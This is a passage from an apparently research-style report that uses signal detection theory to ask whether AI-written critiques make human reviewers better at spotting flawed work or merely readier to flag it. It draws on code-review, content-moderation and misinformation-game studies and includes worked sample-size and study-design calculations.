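The study also casts doubt on using the AI's confidence to decide which items people should check. This approach worked for fact-checking, but on questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether it was right. Letting people decide some of the questions the AI was unsure about raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the study was much too small to detect a gain of that size reliably.

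### Judging before seeing the AI

A common remedy, called a cognitive forcing function, is to have reviewers reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list this and getting a second opinion among the few measures that have improved reliance. Showing the AI's uncertainty, or explaining its advice with examples or important features, generally had no effect. But 20 of their 22 studies tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to professional reviewers.

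*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. People who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad. If so, judging first makes reviewers more reluctant to take advice without making them better at evaluating it.

Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. With the 70% reviewer and the 80% AI from the earlier example, the AI correctly disagrees with the reviewer in 24% of cases and wrongly disagrees in 14%. To break even, judging first must lower the share of wrong advice the reviewer accepts by 1.7 percentage points for each point it lowers the share of correct advice they accept.

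Berger and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the reviewer never sees the AI's verdict. If the reviewer and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's verdict, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with unaided decisions from their ten datasets. The method beat AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI explained its advice.

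Part of the gain may come simply from having a second person, whom the procedure needed in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than AI advice. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, presumably because people often misjudge the same cases as the AI. The procedure therefore suits a clinic that wants the most correct diagnoses better than a developer who wants people to catch the AI's mistakes. It also uses only the AI's verdict, so reviewers would not see the reasons that make a critique useful.

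### Showing evidence without a verdict

The DeepMind experiments are the best evidence for this remedy, at least for raters without much practice. A survey result in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is consistent with this. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying more. But this is a correlation, and people who distrust an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence.

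Benk and Miller tested a similar idea in the word-puzzle experiment described earlier. A recommendation lowered people's criterion, but tools for exploring the evidence did not. Accuracy was about the same in every group.

Another group had both the recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives. Their criterion was 0.21 lower than that of people working alone, almost the same drop as for people who saw only the recommendation (0.19), so the tools did not undo the recommendation's effect. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the training puzzles and the test, but people working alone or exploring without a recommendation did not.

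Avoiding the shift took time and brought no clear gain in accuracy. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on a puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only the recommendation. The shift was not necessarily harmful, because people working alone were very cautious and a lower criterion may have brought them closer to the best one. The shift would matter more for reviewers who already flag too readily.

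Withholding the AI's verdict is harder with a written critique. A critic could show the input that makes a program crash, or the passage that a summary contradicts, without saying that the work is bad. But the choice of what to show still implies a verdict, because a reviewer who sees only passages that seem to contradict a summary will guess what the critic concluded.

### Showing arguments for both sides

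In the DeepMind experiments, showing raters a debate that presented both sides did not lead them into the AI's mistakes, but it did not help them when the AI was right either. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters without help. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and that the debate gave raters twice as much text to read as the next longest form of help.

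Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had more success. In their experiment, 450 people in Germany looked through a mock social media feed and reported illegal posts, choosing which law each post broke. A third had no AI help, another third saw one suggested law with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. Each person with AI help reported one post where the AI was right and one where the researchers had made it wrong.

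| What people saw | Correct law chosen, AI right | Correct law chosen, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The difference when the AI was wrong was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference when it was right was not statistically significant, but the study could not rule out a real loss. If both differences are taken at face value, arguments for both sides lead to more correct reports unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

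The arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as confusing hate speech with incitement. They helped less when the AI pointed to an irrelevant law, a mistake people usually noticed anyway. This is encouraging for AI critiques, because a critic's plausible mistakes are the ones reviewers are most likely to accept.

It is less clear that the arguments themselves made the difference. The version with one suggestion highlighted the wrong law, while the version with arguments for both sides highlighted nothing and only gave the wrong law stronger arguments. Removing the highlight might have been enough. People who saw arguments for both sides also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the AI was right, and did not write better explanations of their reports.

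The experiment also doesn't show whether arguments for both sides make people more willing to object. Its main results are about which law people chose for posts that were illegal. The feed also contained ten harmless posts, which could have shown how often people raised false alarms, but the researchers excluded some participants for reporting them.

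## What extra flags cost when AI reviewers are in daily use

A reviewer who flags more without judging better still catches more flaws. Whether that is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common flaws are and how much harm missed flaws and false alarms each do. Companies that use AI reviewers every day have begun to report the problems that false alarms cause them.

### When a lower cutoff pays

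Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are flawed, and a reviewer has the hit and false-alarm rates from case A in the earlier worked example. Without help, the reviewer flags 60% of the flawed items and 20% of the sound ones, which makes 30 hits and 190 false alarms. With AI critiques, the rates rise to 78% and 37%, which makes 39 hits and about 352 false alarms. The critiques therefore add nine hits and about 162 false alarms, or about 18 false alarms for each extra flaw caught.

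Only about one in 19 of the extra flags points to a real flaw, hardly better than the one in 20 items that are flawed overall. The shift is therefore worthwhile only if missing a flaw does more harm than about 18 false alarms. If dismissing a false alarm takes ten minutes, missing a flaw has to be worse than losing three hours of work. Missing a security hole is easily that bad, but missing a misspelt variable name is not.

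The same shift looks much better in a test where half of the items are flawed, because it adds only 17 false alarms for 18 extra hits. It is worthwhile there if a miss does at least about as much harm as a false alarm. A company that tested critiques on such a set, then used them on work with a 5% flaw rate, would get 19 times as many false alarms for each extra flaw it caught.

The earlier formula for the ideal cutoff assumed that misses and false alarms were equally costly. When the costs differ, the best cutoff is the point where flagging an item and passing it have the same expected cost:

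best c = ln[(sound items / flawed items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

The table applies this to the 1,000 items, for a reviewer with a d' of 1.10.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Flaws caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.68 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 13 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 24 | 122 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 35 | 261 |
| 50 | −0.88 | 46 | 598 |

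If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, this reviewer should flag almost nothing. The reviewer's cutoff without critiques is 0.29, which is ideal when a miss is about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. With critiques, the cutoff drops to −0.22, which is ideal when a miss is about 24 times as bad.

Telling reviewers to be stricter would also catch the nine extra flaws, without AI and at almost no cost.

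The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight. The 300th may do more harm than the first, because people may have stopped reading the flags by then.

### An education company's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners and chatbots. It uses other AI models to flag particular failures in the tools' output, including false claims and excessive praise. Analysts then investigate the flags and decide whether the product needs to change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate these flags.

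A second AI model re-examined 140,000 failures flagged over six months and did not confirm 94% of them. On another occasion, a vendor upgraded the model behind the check for factual accuracy, and the share of outputs that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff spent time finding out that the outputs were no less accurate than before and that the upgraded model was just much more likely to fail them.

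False alarms outnumber real failures when failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 is bad and an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, analysts get about ten false alarms for every real failure, even if the evaluator catches every failure.

The company made three changes to its 21 evaluators. Many now repeat the same check up to five times and raise a flag only if every run finds a failure. Staff chose the AI model that worked best for each evaluator. They also reworded many of the instructions so that borderline cases and isolated lapses would pass.

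On 2,482 invented test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88. False alarms fell from 3,978 to 45, while real failures flagged rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are right, rose from 0.6% to 49%. Requiring stronger evidence would not by itself have helped the evaluators catch more failures, so they appear to have become better at telling real failures from false alarms.

The size of that improvement is uncertain. Staff used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original 4,002 flags but checked all of the later 88 by hand, so they may have overlooked real failures in the first group. They had also tuned the evaluators on the same test cases. In a separate test, the new evaluators caught all 570 failures that staff had designed to be blatant, but nobody measured how many milder failures they missed.

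### AI code review at work

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at the appliance maker Beko accepted 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. But the average time to close a pull request (a proposed code change) rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The time fell from about six hours to three in one project and rose from 20 hours to 31 in another. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed, but developers do have to spend time on correct comments as well as wrong ones.

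*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes nine developers' use of a review tool over 15 days. The tool was built on small, now outdated models. Four developers said it saved them time, and two used it only once. Four said the unsatisfactory reviews sometimes just explained the code, three said they focused on irrelevant matters, and two said they were factually incorrect.

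*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But developers who used AI for review did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume of code. This may be because the busiest developers are the most likely to use AI.

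### How often developers act on AI comments

Two studies of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, differ widely on how developers respond to AI reviewers. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and found that developers had marked most as resolved. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that developers in 300 projects adopted only about one in six of the code changes AI reviewers suggested. At Uber, by contrast, engineers address AI comments more often than human ones, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Code Review Platform at Scale* (2025).

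| Source | AI reviewer | What counted as acting | AI comments acted on | Human comments acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Beko's reviewer | Developer accepted the comment | 73.8% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot | Someone marked the discussion resolved | 72.9% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor | Same | 67.2% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex | Same | 54.8% | – |
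| ZenML | Uber's reviewer | Engineer addressed the comment | 65% | 51% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's reviewer | Author changed the code | 52.7% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | Developer adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |

Much of the spread probably comes from what each source counted. Marking a discussion as resolved takes one click, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if the final code moved closer to it and the project kept the change.

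The low adoption rate in their study also reflects how many suggestions the AI reviewers made. Developers adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 AI suggestions and about 14,500 of the 25,673 human ones. They did not adopt the other 73,400 or so AI suggestions, compared with about 11,200 human ones. An AI reviewer with a lower cutoff for flagging code would produce this pattern, but so would one that was worse at telling good code from bad.

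Some of the suggestions that developers didn't adopt had identified real problems. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had drawn a response. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. In 16.4%, the change was unnecessary or someone had already made it.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who receive many false alarms may learn to ignore the true ones too. This cry-wolf effect can reverse the benefit of flagging more readily.

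Suppose the reviewer's flags in the 1,000-item example go to the people who produced the work. If they check every flag, they fix 30 flaws before the shift and 39 after it. But if the larger number of flags leads them to ignore more than 23% of the flags at random, they will fix fewer than 30 flaws, even though the reviewer is catching more.

Reviewers can lose the benefit of AI critiques in a similar way if they stop reading them. Their performance should then fall back to the unaided level, or may fall below it if they have got used to leaving part of the search to the AI.

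One developer told Newman and colleagues that an early review bot was "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". In their survey, 45% of respondents said that code authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. Zhong and colleagues found that 85–87% of discussions started by AI reviewers ended after the first comment, compared with about half of those in which a person reviewed human-written code. Radiologists also learned to dismiss nearly all the marks made by older mammography software.

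Developers can fix a problem without replying to the comment that raised it, so an unanswered comment was not necessarily ignored. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question about AI comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. Rohlfs and colleagues cite research on product warnings which found that frequent warnings can make people more vigilant. None of these studies followed the same reviewers long enough to show whether an early gain turned into a loss, so such a reversal is plausible but unproven.

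A false alarm can also do harm when people act on it. Another developer in Newman and colleagues' study described AI comments that seem sensible at first glance but lead people to break correct code.

### Fewer comments or fewer misses

Like OpenAI, many companies that build AI reviewers try to limit false alarms, even if it means missing some bugs. GitHub says in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that it tracks whether developers like the comments and resolve the flagged issues before accepting the code, and that it does not aim for as many comments as possible. Atlassian, another maker of software tools, selects comments that a model predicts will lead to a code change.

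Cynthia and colleagues found that developers were most likely to resolve a comment if it came with a ready-made code change, and less likely if it was long and complex. A tool that selects comments people are likely to act on may therefore favour easy fixes over subtle bugs that take time to understand.

Augment Code, which sells a competing tool, argues that strict limits on false alarms hide real defects. It recommends searching broadly, then filtering out false alarms before developers see them. This works only if the filter can tell real problems from invented ones. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tested how well AI models do this, using comments that experts had checked. A model trained for the task was right 76.6% of the time. A filter that let every comment through would be right about 64% of the time on a similar mix, since that is the share of sound comments in the whole collection.

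Developers complain about both missed issues and unhelpful comments. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Fewer reported frequent nitpicking (42%), too many comments (39%) or inaccurate ones (35%). This suggests that developers notice when a tool flags too little, but it doesn't show that the tools should flag more, because even an excellent reviewer will often miss something.

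No single cutoff can suit every project, because a missed bug does more harm in some than in others. Trębacz and colleagues let developers instruct their AI reviewer to report only the most critical and certain bugs, as many findings as possible, or anything in between. This leaves the choice to people who know how much harm a bug would do them.

### The flaws nobody found

Usage data can give a rough idea of how often an AI reviewer's flags are right, but not of what share of the real bugs it catches. Suppose a tool makes 100 comments and 50 of them identify real bugs. It caught 83% of the bugs if the code contained 60, but only 10% if the code contained 500. The usage data would be the same in both cases because it doesn't include bugs that nobody found.

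A tool that commented only when it was almost certain would have a very high acceptance rate, however many bugs it missed, so it is easy to mistake a tool that comments less for a better one. *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes how OpenHands, a maker of coding tools, evaluates its own review bot. OpenHands counts a pull request with no suggestions as having perfect precision. It measures coverage as the bot's share of all the suggestions that developers incorporated. A bug that both the bot and the human reviewers missed lowers neither score.

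Such bugs may be common, because different reviewers notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues they had raised, but it also raised many others, about 40% of which were meaningful. When two reviewers overlap so little, there are probably more issues that neither has found.

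Records can also be wrong about whether developers fixed the problems they did find. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved and found that developers had accepted the AI's comment in 114. The opposite mistake is also possible. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) tested a rule that treats a problem as solved once someone has changed the line it refers to. In artificial histories of small programs built for the test, the rule was wrong in 73% of cases where the problem was still there. The error rate in real projects may be quite different.

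*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested AI reviewers on 1,000 old pull requests from public projects, each with a bug that people had since confirmed. The best AI reviewer listed the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the code, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. A company that tested the AI only on bugs its own reviewers had caught would therefore overestimate the share of bugs it finds. The lower figure still leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered, and the test did not count false alarms.

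## How to design a study that separates the two effects

Records from daily use leave out the flaws nobody found. In an experiment, researchers choose the items and can know in advance which ones are flawed. They can still reach the wrong conclusion, as happened in research on games that teach people to spot fake news.

### Games that made people more suspicious

In the browser game *Bad News*, people spend about 15 minutes spreading fake news and learning the techniques behind it. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. To test the games, researchers asked people to rate headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing. Players trusted fake headlines less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the games help people detect misinformation. But one team left the ratings of true headlines out of its main analysis, and another did not report them.

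Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these papers with ROC curves. They measured discrimination by the AUC and used a separate index for how readily people called news fake. The table gives the average change from before to after, in standard deviations. The control groups played Tetris or no game.

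| | Players | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Readiness to call news fake | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

The players had mostly become more willing to call any headline fake, including the true ones. Their improvement at telling true headlines from fake ones was statistically significant on its own, so without the control groups the games would have seemed slightly effective.

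The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. A rough 95% interval for the difference in discrimination runs from −0.2 to +0.4, so a useful gain is still possible. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Their co-author Sander van der Linden also co-wrote the first evaluation of *Bad News*. The dispute remains open, but both sides now measure discrimination and bias separately.

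The choice of headlines also matters. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, discrimination rose slightly, but the test had only two true headlines, both about widely reported events. According to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, people already trusted these headlines so much that the test could not properly measure a change.

An Indian study found a larger gain, but everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Even the people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so an easier second set cannot fully explain the earlier gain.

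### Five kinds of item

A study of AI critiques needs flawed and sound items, some with critiques and some without. It needs both valid critiques, which name a real flaw, and misleading ones, which name a flaw that isn't there and leave out any real one. A sound item can't have a valid critique, so there are five combinations: flawed items with a valid critique, a misleading critique or none, and sound items with a misleading critique or none.

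| Item | Critique | What the reviewers' decisions show |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | None | The unaided hit rate |
| Sound | None | The unaided false-alarm rate |
| Flawed | Valid | Whether a correct objection helps people catch the flaw |
| Flawed | Misleading | Whether a wrong objection distracts people from the real flaw, or makes them reject the item for a bad reason |
| Sound | Misleading | How often people believe in an invented flaw |

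Suppose three reviewers each flag 60% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones when they work alone. When an item comes with a critique, the first reviewer becomes more willing to flag it. The second accepts half of all critiques unread and otherwise judges as before. The third checks every critique, learns from the valid ones and dismisses the misleading ones. The last column compares flawed items that have valid critiques with sound items that have misleading ones.

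| Reviewer | Flags, flawed item with valid critique | Flags, flawed item with misleading critique | Flags, sound item with misleading critique | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readier to flag | 78% | 78% | 37% | 1.10 |
| Accepts half unread | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Checks every critique | 85% | 60% | 20% | 1.88 |

A study with only flawed items and valid critiques would show a large improvement for all three reviewers. Adding misleading critiques of flawed items would identify the reviewer who checks the critiques, because that reviewer's hit rate depends on whether the critique is right. The other two would still look almost identical unless the study also included sound items, which would show that one of them now rejects most of the good work that the critic objects to.

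### Confidence ratings

If reviewers rate each item instead of making a yes-or-no decision, each condition gives several points on the ROC curve rather than one. A reviewer might rate each item from 1 ("surely sound") to 4 ("surely flawed"). The researchers then calculate what the hit and false-alarm rates would have been if the reviewer had flagged only the 4s, then the 3s and 4s, and so on.

| Ratings that count as a flag | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged |
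|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 35% | 7% |
| 3 or 4 | 60% | 20% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 85% | 47% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Each row is a point on the curve. Starting from zero on both axes, straight lines between the points enclose an area of

AUC = ½ × Σ (hit rate + next hit rate) × (next false-alarm rate − false-alarm rate)

which comes to 0.76 here. The smooth curve for a d' of 1.10 has an area of 0.78. The straight lines cut slightly below it, so this method gives an underestimate, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out. They prefer it because it does not assume that the two distributions have any particular shape.

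If critiques only make the reviewer more willing to flag, the three rates for flawed items might become 53%, 78% and 93%, and those for sound items 15%, 37% and 65%. All three points on the ROC curve have moved, but the AUC is still 0.76.

Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether the two distributions differ in spread. If both are normal, the points form a straight line once the researchers convert the rates to z-scores. With hits on the vertical axis, the slope of the line equals the spread of the sound items divided by the spread of the flawed ones. In this example the slope is about 1. If the flawed items varied 1.4 times as much as the sound ones, the slope would be about 0.7, and the researchers should use d_a or the AUC instead of d'.

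Average ratings are a poor substitute for d' because, as Seabrooke and colleagues note, even the gap between the average ratings of true and false headlines mixes discrimination with bias. Suppose a very cautious reviewer has the same d' of 1.10 but rates only 5% of sound items as 3 or 4. That reviewer's average ratings for flawed and sound items might be only 0.72 points apart. If the reviewer became less cautious and matched the rates in the table, the gap would grow to 1.06 points with no change in discrimination.

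*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two judges can have the same AUC and very different cutoffs. A study should therefore report both AUC and c, which measures the cutoff, because the cutoff affects how much good work reviewers reject.

### Choosing between two answers

Researchers can largely avoid the cutoff by showing a reviewer one flawed and one sound answer and asking which is flawed. In the simple model, d' then follows from the share of correct choices:

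d' = √2 × z(share correct)

A reviewer who is unsure which of two answers to pick may still tend to choose the one on the left, so researchers should randomise the positions. If only one answer has a critique, the reviewer can pick that one without reading anything, so both answers should have the same number of critiques, of similar length and tone.

OpenAI's two critique teams both ran forced-choice tests, in which reviewers choose between two answers, but these tests cannot replace ordinary review. Most reviewers see one piece of work at a time, and forced choice does not show how often they would reject sound work. Comparing two programs line by line may also expose a bug that a reviewer would miss in either program alone. A good study would use ratings for the main test and forced choice as a check on a subset of items.

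### Small numbers and different reviewers

When a test has few items, the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1 limits how high d' can go. The Indian studies of *Bad News* used six false and two true headlines in each test, so a perfect score gives a corrected d' of about 2.4. With 40 items of each kind, the maximum is about 4.5.

The correction also pulls a rate further towards 50% when it is based on fewer items. If reviewers judged 40 items without critiques but only 10 with them, the correction would lower d' more in the critique condition. Researchers can avoid this by using equal numbers of items in the conditions they compare and by applying the correction to every reviewer, not just those with perfect rates.

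Pooling everyone's decisions avoids most rates of 0 and 1, but it creates a worse problem. Suppose two reviewers both have a d' of 2, but one flags readily (c = −1) and the other reluctantly (c = 1). Together they flag 74% of flawed items and 26% of sound ones, which gives a d' of only 1.28. If critiques led both reviewers to use the same cutoff, the pooled d' would rise to 2 even though neither reviewer had improved.

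A regression model can estimate everything at once while allowing for such differences. Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, explain how to fit models of this kind to judgements of whether people are lying. For critiques, the model would be

z(chance of a flag) = a + b × flawed + k × critique + g × flawed × critique

where "flawed" is ½ for a flawed item and −½ for a sound one, and "critique" is 1 if the reviewer sees a critique and 0 otherwise. Without critiques, d' is b and the criterion is −a. Critiques change the criterion by −k and d' by g. The question of this report is therefore whether g is above zero, whatever k turns out to be.

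The model should let all four numbers vary between reviewers. It should also let a and k vary between items, because some flaws are easier to see and some critiques are more convincing. Otherwise a few unusually helpful critiques could make it look as if critiques help in general. *Signal Detection Models*, another tutorial, covers versions in which the two curves have different widths.

### Did the reviewer find the right flaw?

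If a reviewer rejects a flawed program because of an invented bug, the rejection counts as a hit even though the reviewer hasn't found the real bug. This happens without AI too. *FindTheFlaws* is a group of five datasets in which experts have marked the errors in long answers to hard questions (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In its medical set, a clinician rejected 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the sound ones. On a slightly smaller set of flawed answers, the clinician identified the same error as the reference expert 34% of the time.

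Scoring by location separates better judgment from more flagging. Reviewers mark each place where they see a flaw and rate their confidence in it. The researchers decide in advance how close a mark must be to a real flaw to count, such as in the same sentence or function. At each level of confidence, they plot the share of real flaws that reviewers marked against the average number of wrong marks per sound item. A reviewer who marks everything will find every flaw but will also make many wrong marks.

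If one essay has nine flaws and another has one, counting every flaw equally would let the first essay dominate the results. Researchers can instead calculate the share of flaws found in each item and average those shares. They should also count wrong marks on flawed items separately, because an apparent false alarm there may be a real flaw that nobody had recorded.

### Controls for suspicion, attention and time

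To test whether critiques only make people stricter, a study should include a group that works without critiques but is told to flag more, or is paid a bonus for catching flaws. If this group reaches 78% hits and 37% false alarms, and the group with critiques does the same, the critiques have done no more than the instruction or bonus. The groups' false-alarm rates need not match exactly, because ratings let the researchers compare the groups' whole curves of hits against false alarms.

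Another group should see critiques that seem plausible but carry no information, such as "This may fail on unusual inputs," which is true of most programs. Flawed and unflawed items should receive these critiques equally often. Any change in c then shows how people respond to the presence of an objection alone, while a change in d' suggests that the critiques made people examine the items more closely or distracted them. Seabrooke and colleagues recommend a similar control for the game *Bad News*, in which people would see the same material and game elements without the training. Tetris, used as a control, differs from *Bad News* in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training.

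The empty critiques should match the real ones in length and tone. Tone alone can have an effect, at least on AI models. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) sent polite or authoritative critiques to models that had answered questions. With GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, the authoritative tone raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers by 14.8% and did not improve accuracy.

The order of events needs a control as well, because a second look might help without a critique and people may defend their first answer. Researchers can assign reviewers at random to three procedures:

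- They see the critique from the start.
- They judge first, then see the critique and judge again.
- They judge first, then look again without a critique.

The study randomly assigns reviewers to three groups. The first sees the critique from the start. The second answers first, then sees the critique and can revise. The third answers first, then reviews the work again without a critique and can revise. Comparing the second and third groups shows what the critique adds to a second look. Comparing the first and second shows whether committing to an answer changes how reviewers use the critique.

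### The team's discrimination and the reviewer's own

When a critic objects to only some items, reviewers can raise the team's d' without seeing anything new, as the contingent criterion model shows.

Suppose a critic makes valid objections to 70 of 100 flawed items and misleading objections to another 10. It also makes misleading objections to 30 of 100 sound items. The table shows how the three hypothetical reviewers would perform with this critic if they judged the items it doesn't object to as they would alone.

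| | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Team d' | d' among items with an objection | d' among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readier to flag | 74% | 25% | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Accepts half unread | 76% | 32% | 1.17 | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| Checks every critique | 78% | 20% | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| Critic alone | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | – | – |

All three teams score above the unaided d' of 1.10, but only one reviewer got better at telling flawed items from sound ones. The reviewer who accepts half the critiques unread got worse on the items the critic objected to. The last row, the critic working alone, is a useful benchmark because only the reviewer who checks does better.

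The critic may object mainly to flaws that are easy to see, so d' could be high on those items even for reviewers who never read its objections. The researchers should therefore run the critic on every item in advance and record its verdicts. They can then compare d' for reviewers with and without critiques on the same two groups of items.

It is also worth measuring how well reviewers distinguish flawed items from sound ones among the items the critic didn't object to. If they do this worse with the critic than without it, they may have stopped searching carefully where it raised no objection.

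### How many reviewers and items?

The random error in d' depends on the number of judgements and on the two rates. If N is the number of judgements of each kind,

variance of d' ≈ H(1 − H) / (N × h²) + F(1 − F) / (N × f²)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and h and f are the heights of the standard normal curve at z(H) and z(F). For a reviewer with 60% hits and 20% false alarms, this comes to 3.65/N. If critiques raise the hit rate to 71% without adding false alarms, d' rises by 0.3 to about 1.40, and its variance is 3.80/N. The variance of the difference is the sum, 7.45/N.

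To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs a standard error of about 0.3/2.8, or 0.107. That requires about 650 judgements of flawed items and 650 of sound ones in each condition, or 2,600 altogether.

This assumes that critiques help every reviewer equally. If the true gain instead varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each reviewer judges 20 flawed and 20 sound items in each condition, the study needs about 40 reviewers and 3,200 judgements in total.

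Items also vary, and adding reviewers doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose the effect of a critique on z(chance of a flag) has a standard deviation of 0.5 across items, because some critiques are much clearer than others.

| Flawed items in the pool (and as many sound ones) | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 40 | No number is enough |
| 100 | About 71 |
| 200 | About 52 |
| 400 | About 45 |

With only 40 items of each kind, chance differences in which items the researchers chose cause too much error by themselves. In the larger pools, each reviewer still judges only 80 items, but different reviewers judge different ones. The two standard deviations are guesses, so researchers should estimate them in a pilot study before settling on sample sizes.

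Some published sample-size calculations use a different measure of effect size, so their results don't apply directly here. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, measured in standard deviations of people's individual changes, not in d'. With six flawed and two sound items in each condition, even an 80% chance of detecting a d' difference of 0.3 would require roughly 230 reviewers, assuming no variation between items.

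These numbers are for a single comparison, and each control group needs enough people for its own comparison. A study that finds no significant change in d' has not shown that critiques only make people stricter. To show that, the researchers should state in advance the smallest gain that would matter and then show that the data rule it out. Ruling out a change of 0.3 in either direction takes a slightly larger sample than detecting a change of that size.

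### Planted flaws, natural flaws and FindTheFlaws

Researchers know where planted flaws are and can make them as subtle as they like, but people may plant different flaws from the ones AI models produce by accident. Natural flaws are more realistic, but experts have to find them first, and items whose flaws they miss are wrongly labeled sound. A study that uses both kinds can check whether critiques help equally with each.

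The *FindTheFlaws* datasets offer some of each kind.

| Set | Contents | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 planted them and people checked them |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted them and experts made most of them subtler |
| Python650 | 648 programs, half of them with a bug | GPT-4 planted them and tests confirmed them |
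| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | Natural errors by GPT-4 |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both the right and the wrong answer |

CELS suits scoring by location because at least two experts judged every sentence. The analysis leaves out sentences on which they disagreed. Python650 suits the crossed design because it includes one argument for and one against every program. An argument against a correct program is a ready-made misleading critique. Some arguments against faulty programs also misidentify the fault, which provides examples for the hardest cell to fill, faulty programs with misleading critiques.

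Even experts struggle to label such material. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer, so Recchia and colleagues excluded those questions as unreliable. They also found problems in half of the arguments that reached the right verdict on a program. Researchers should check the sound items as thoroughly as the flawed ones, and ideally have someone recheck any "sound" item that many reviewers reject.

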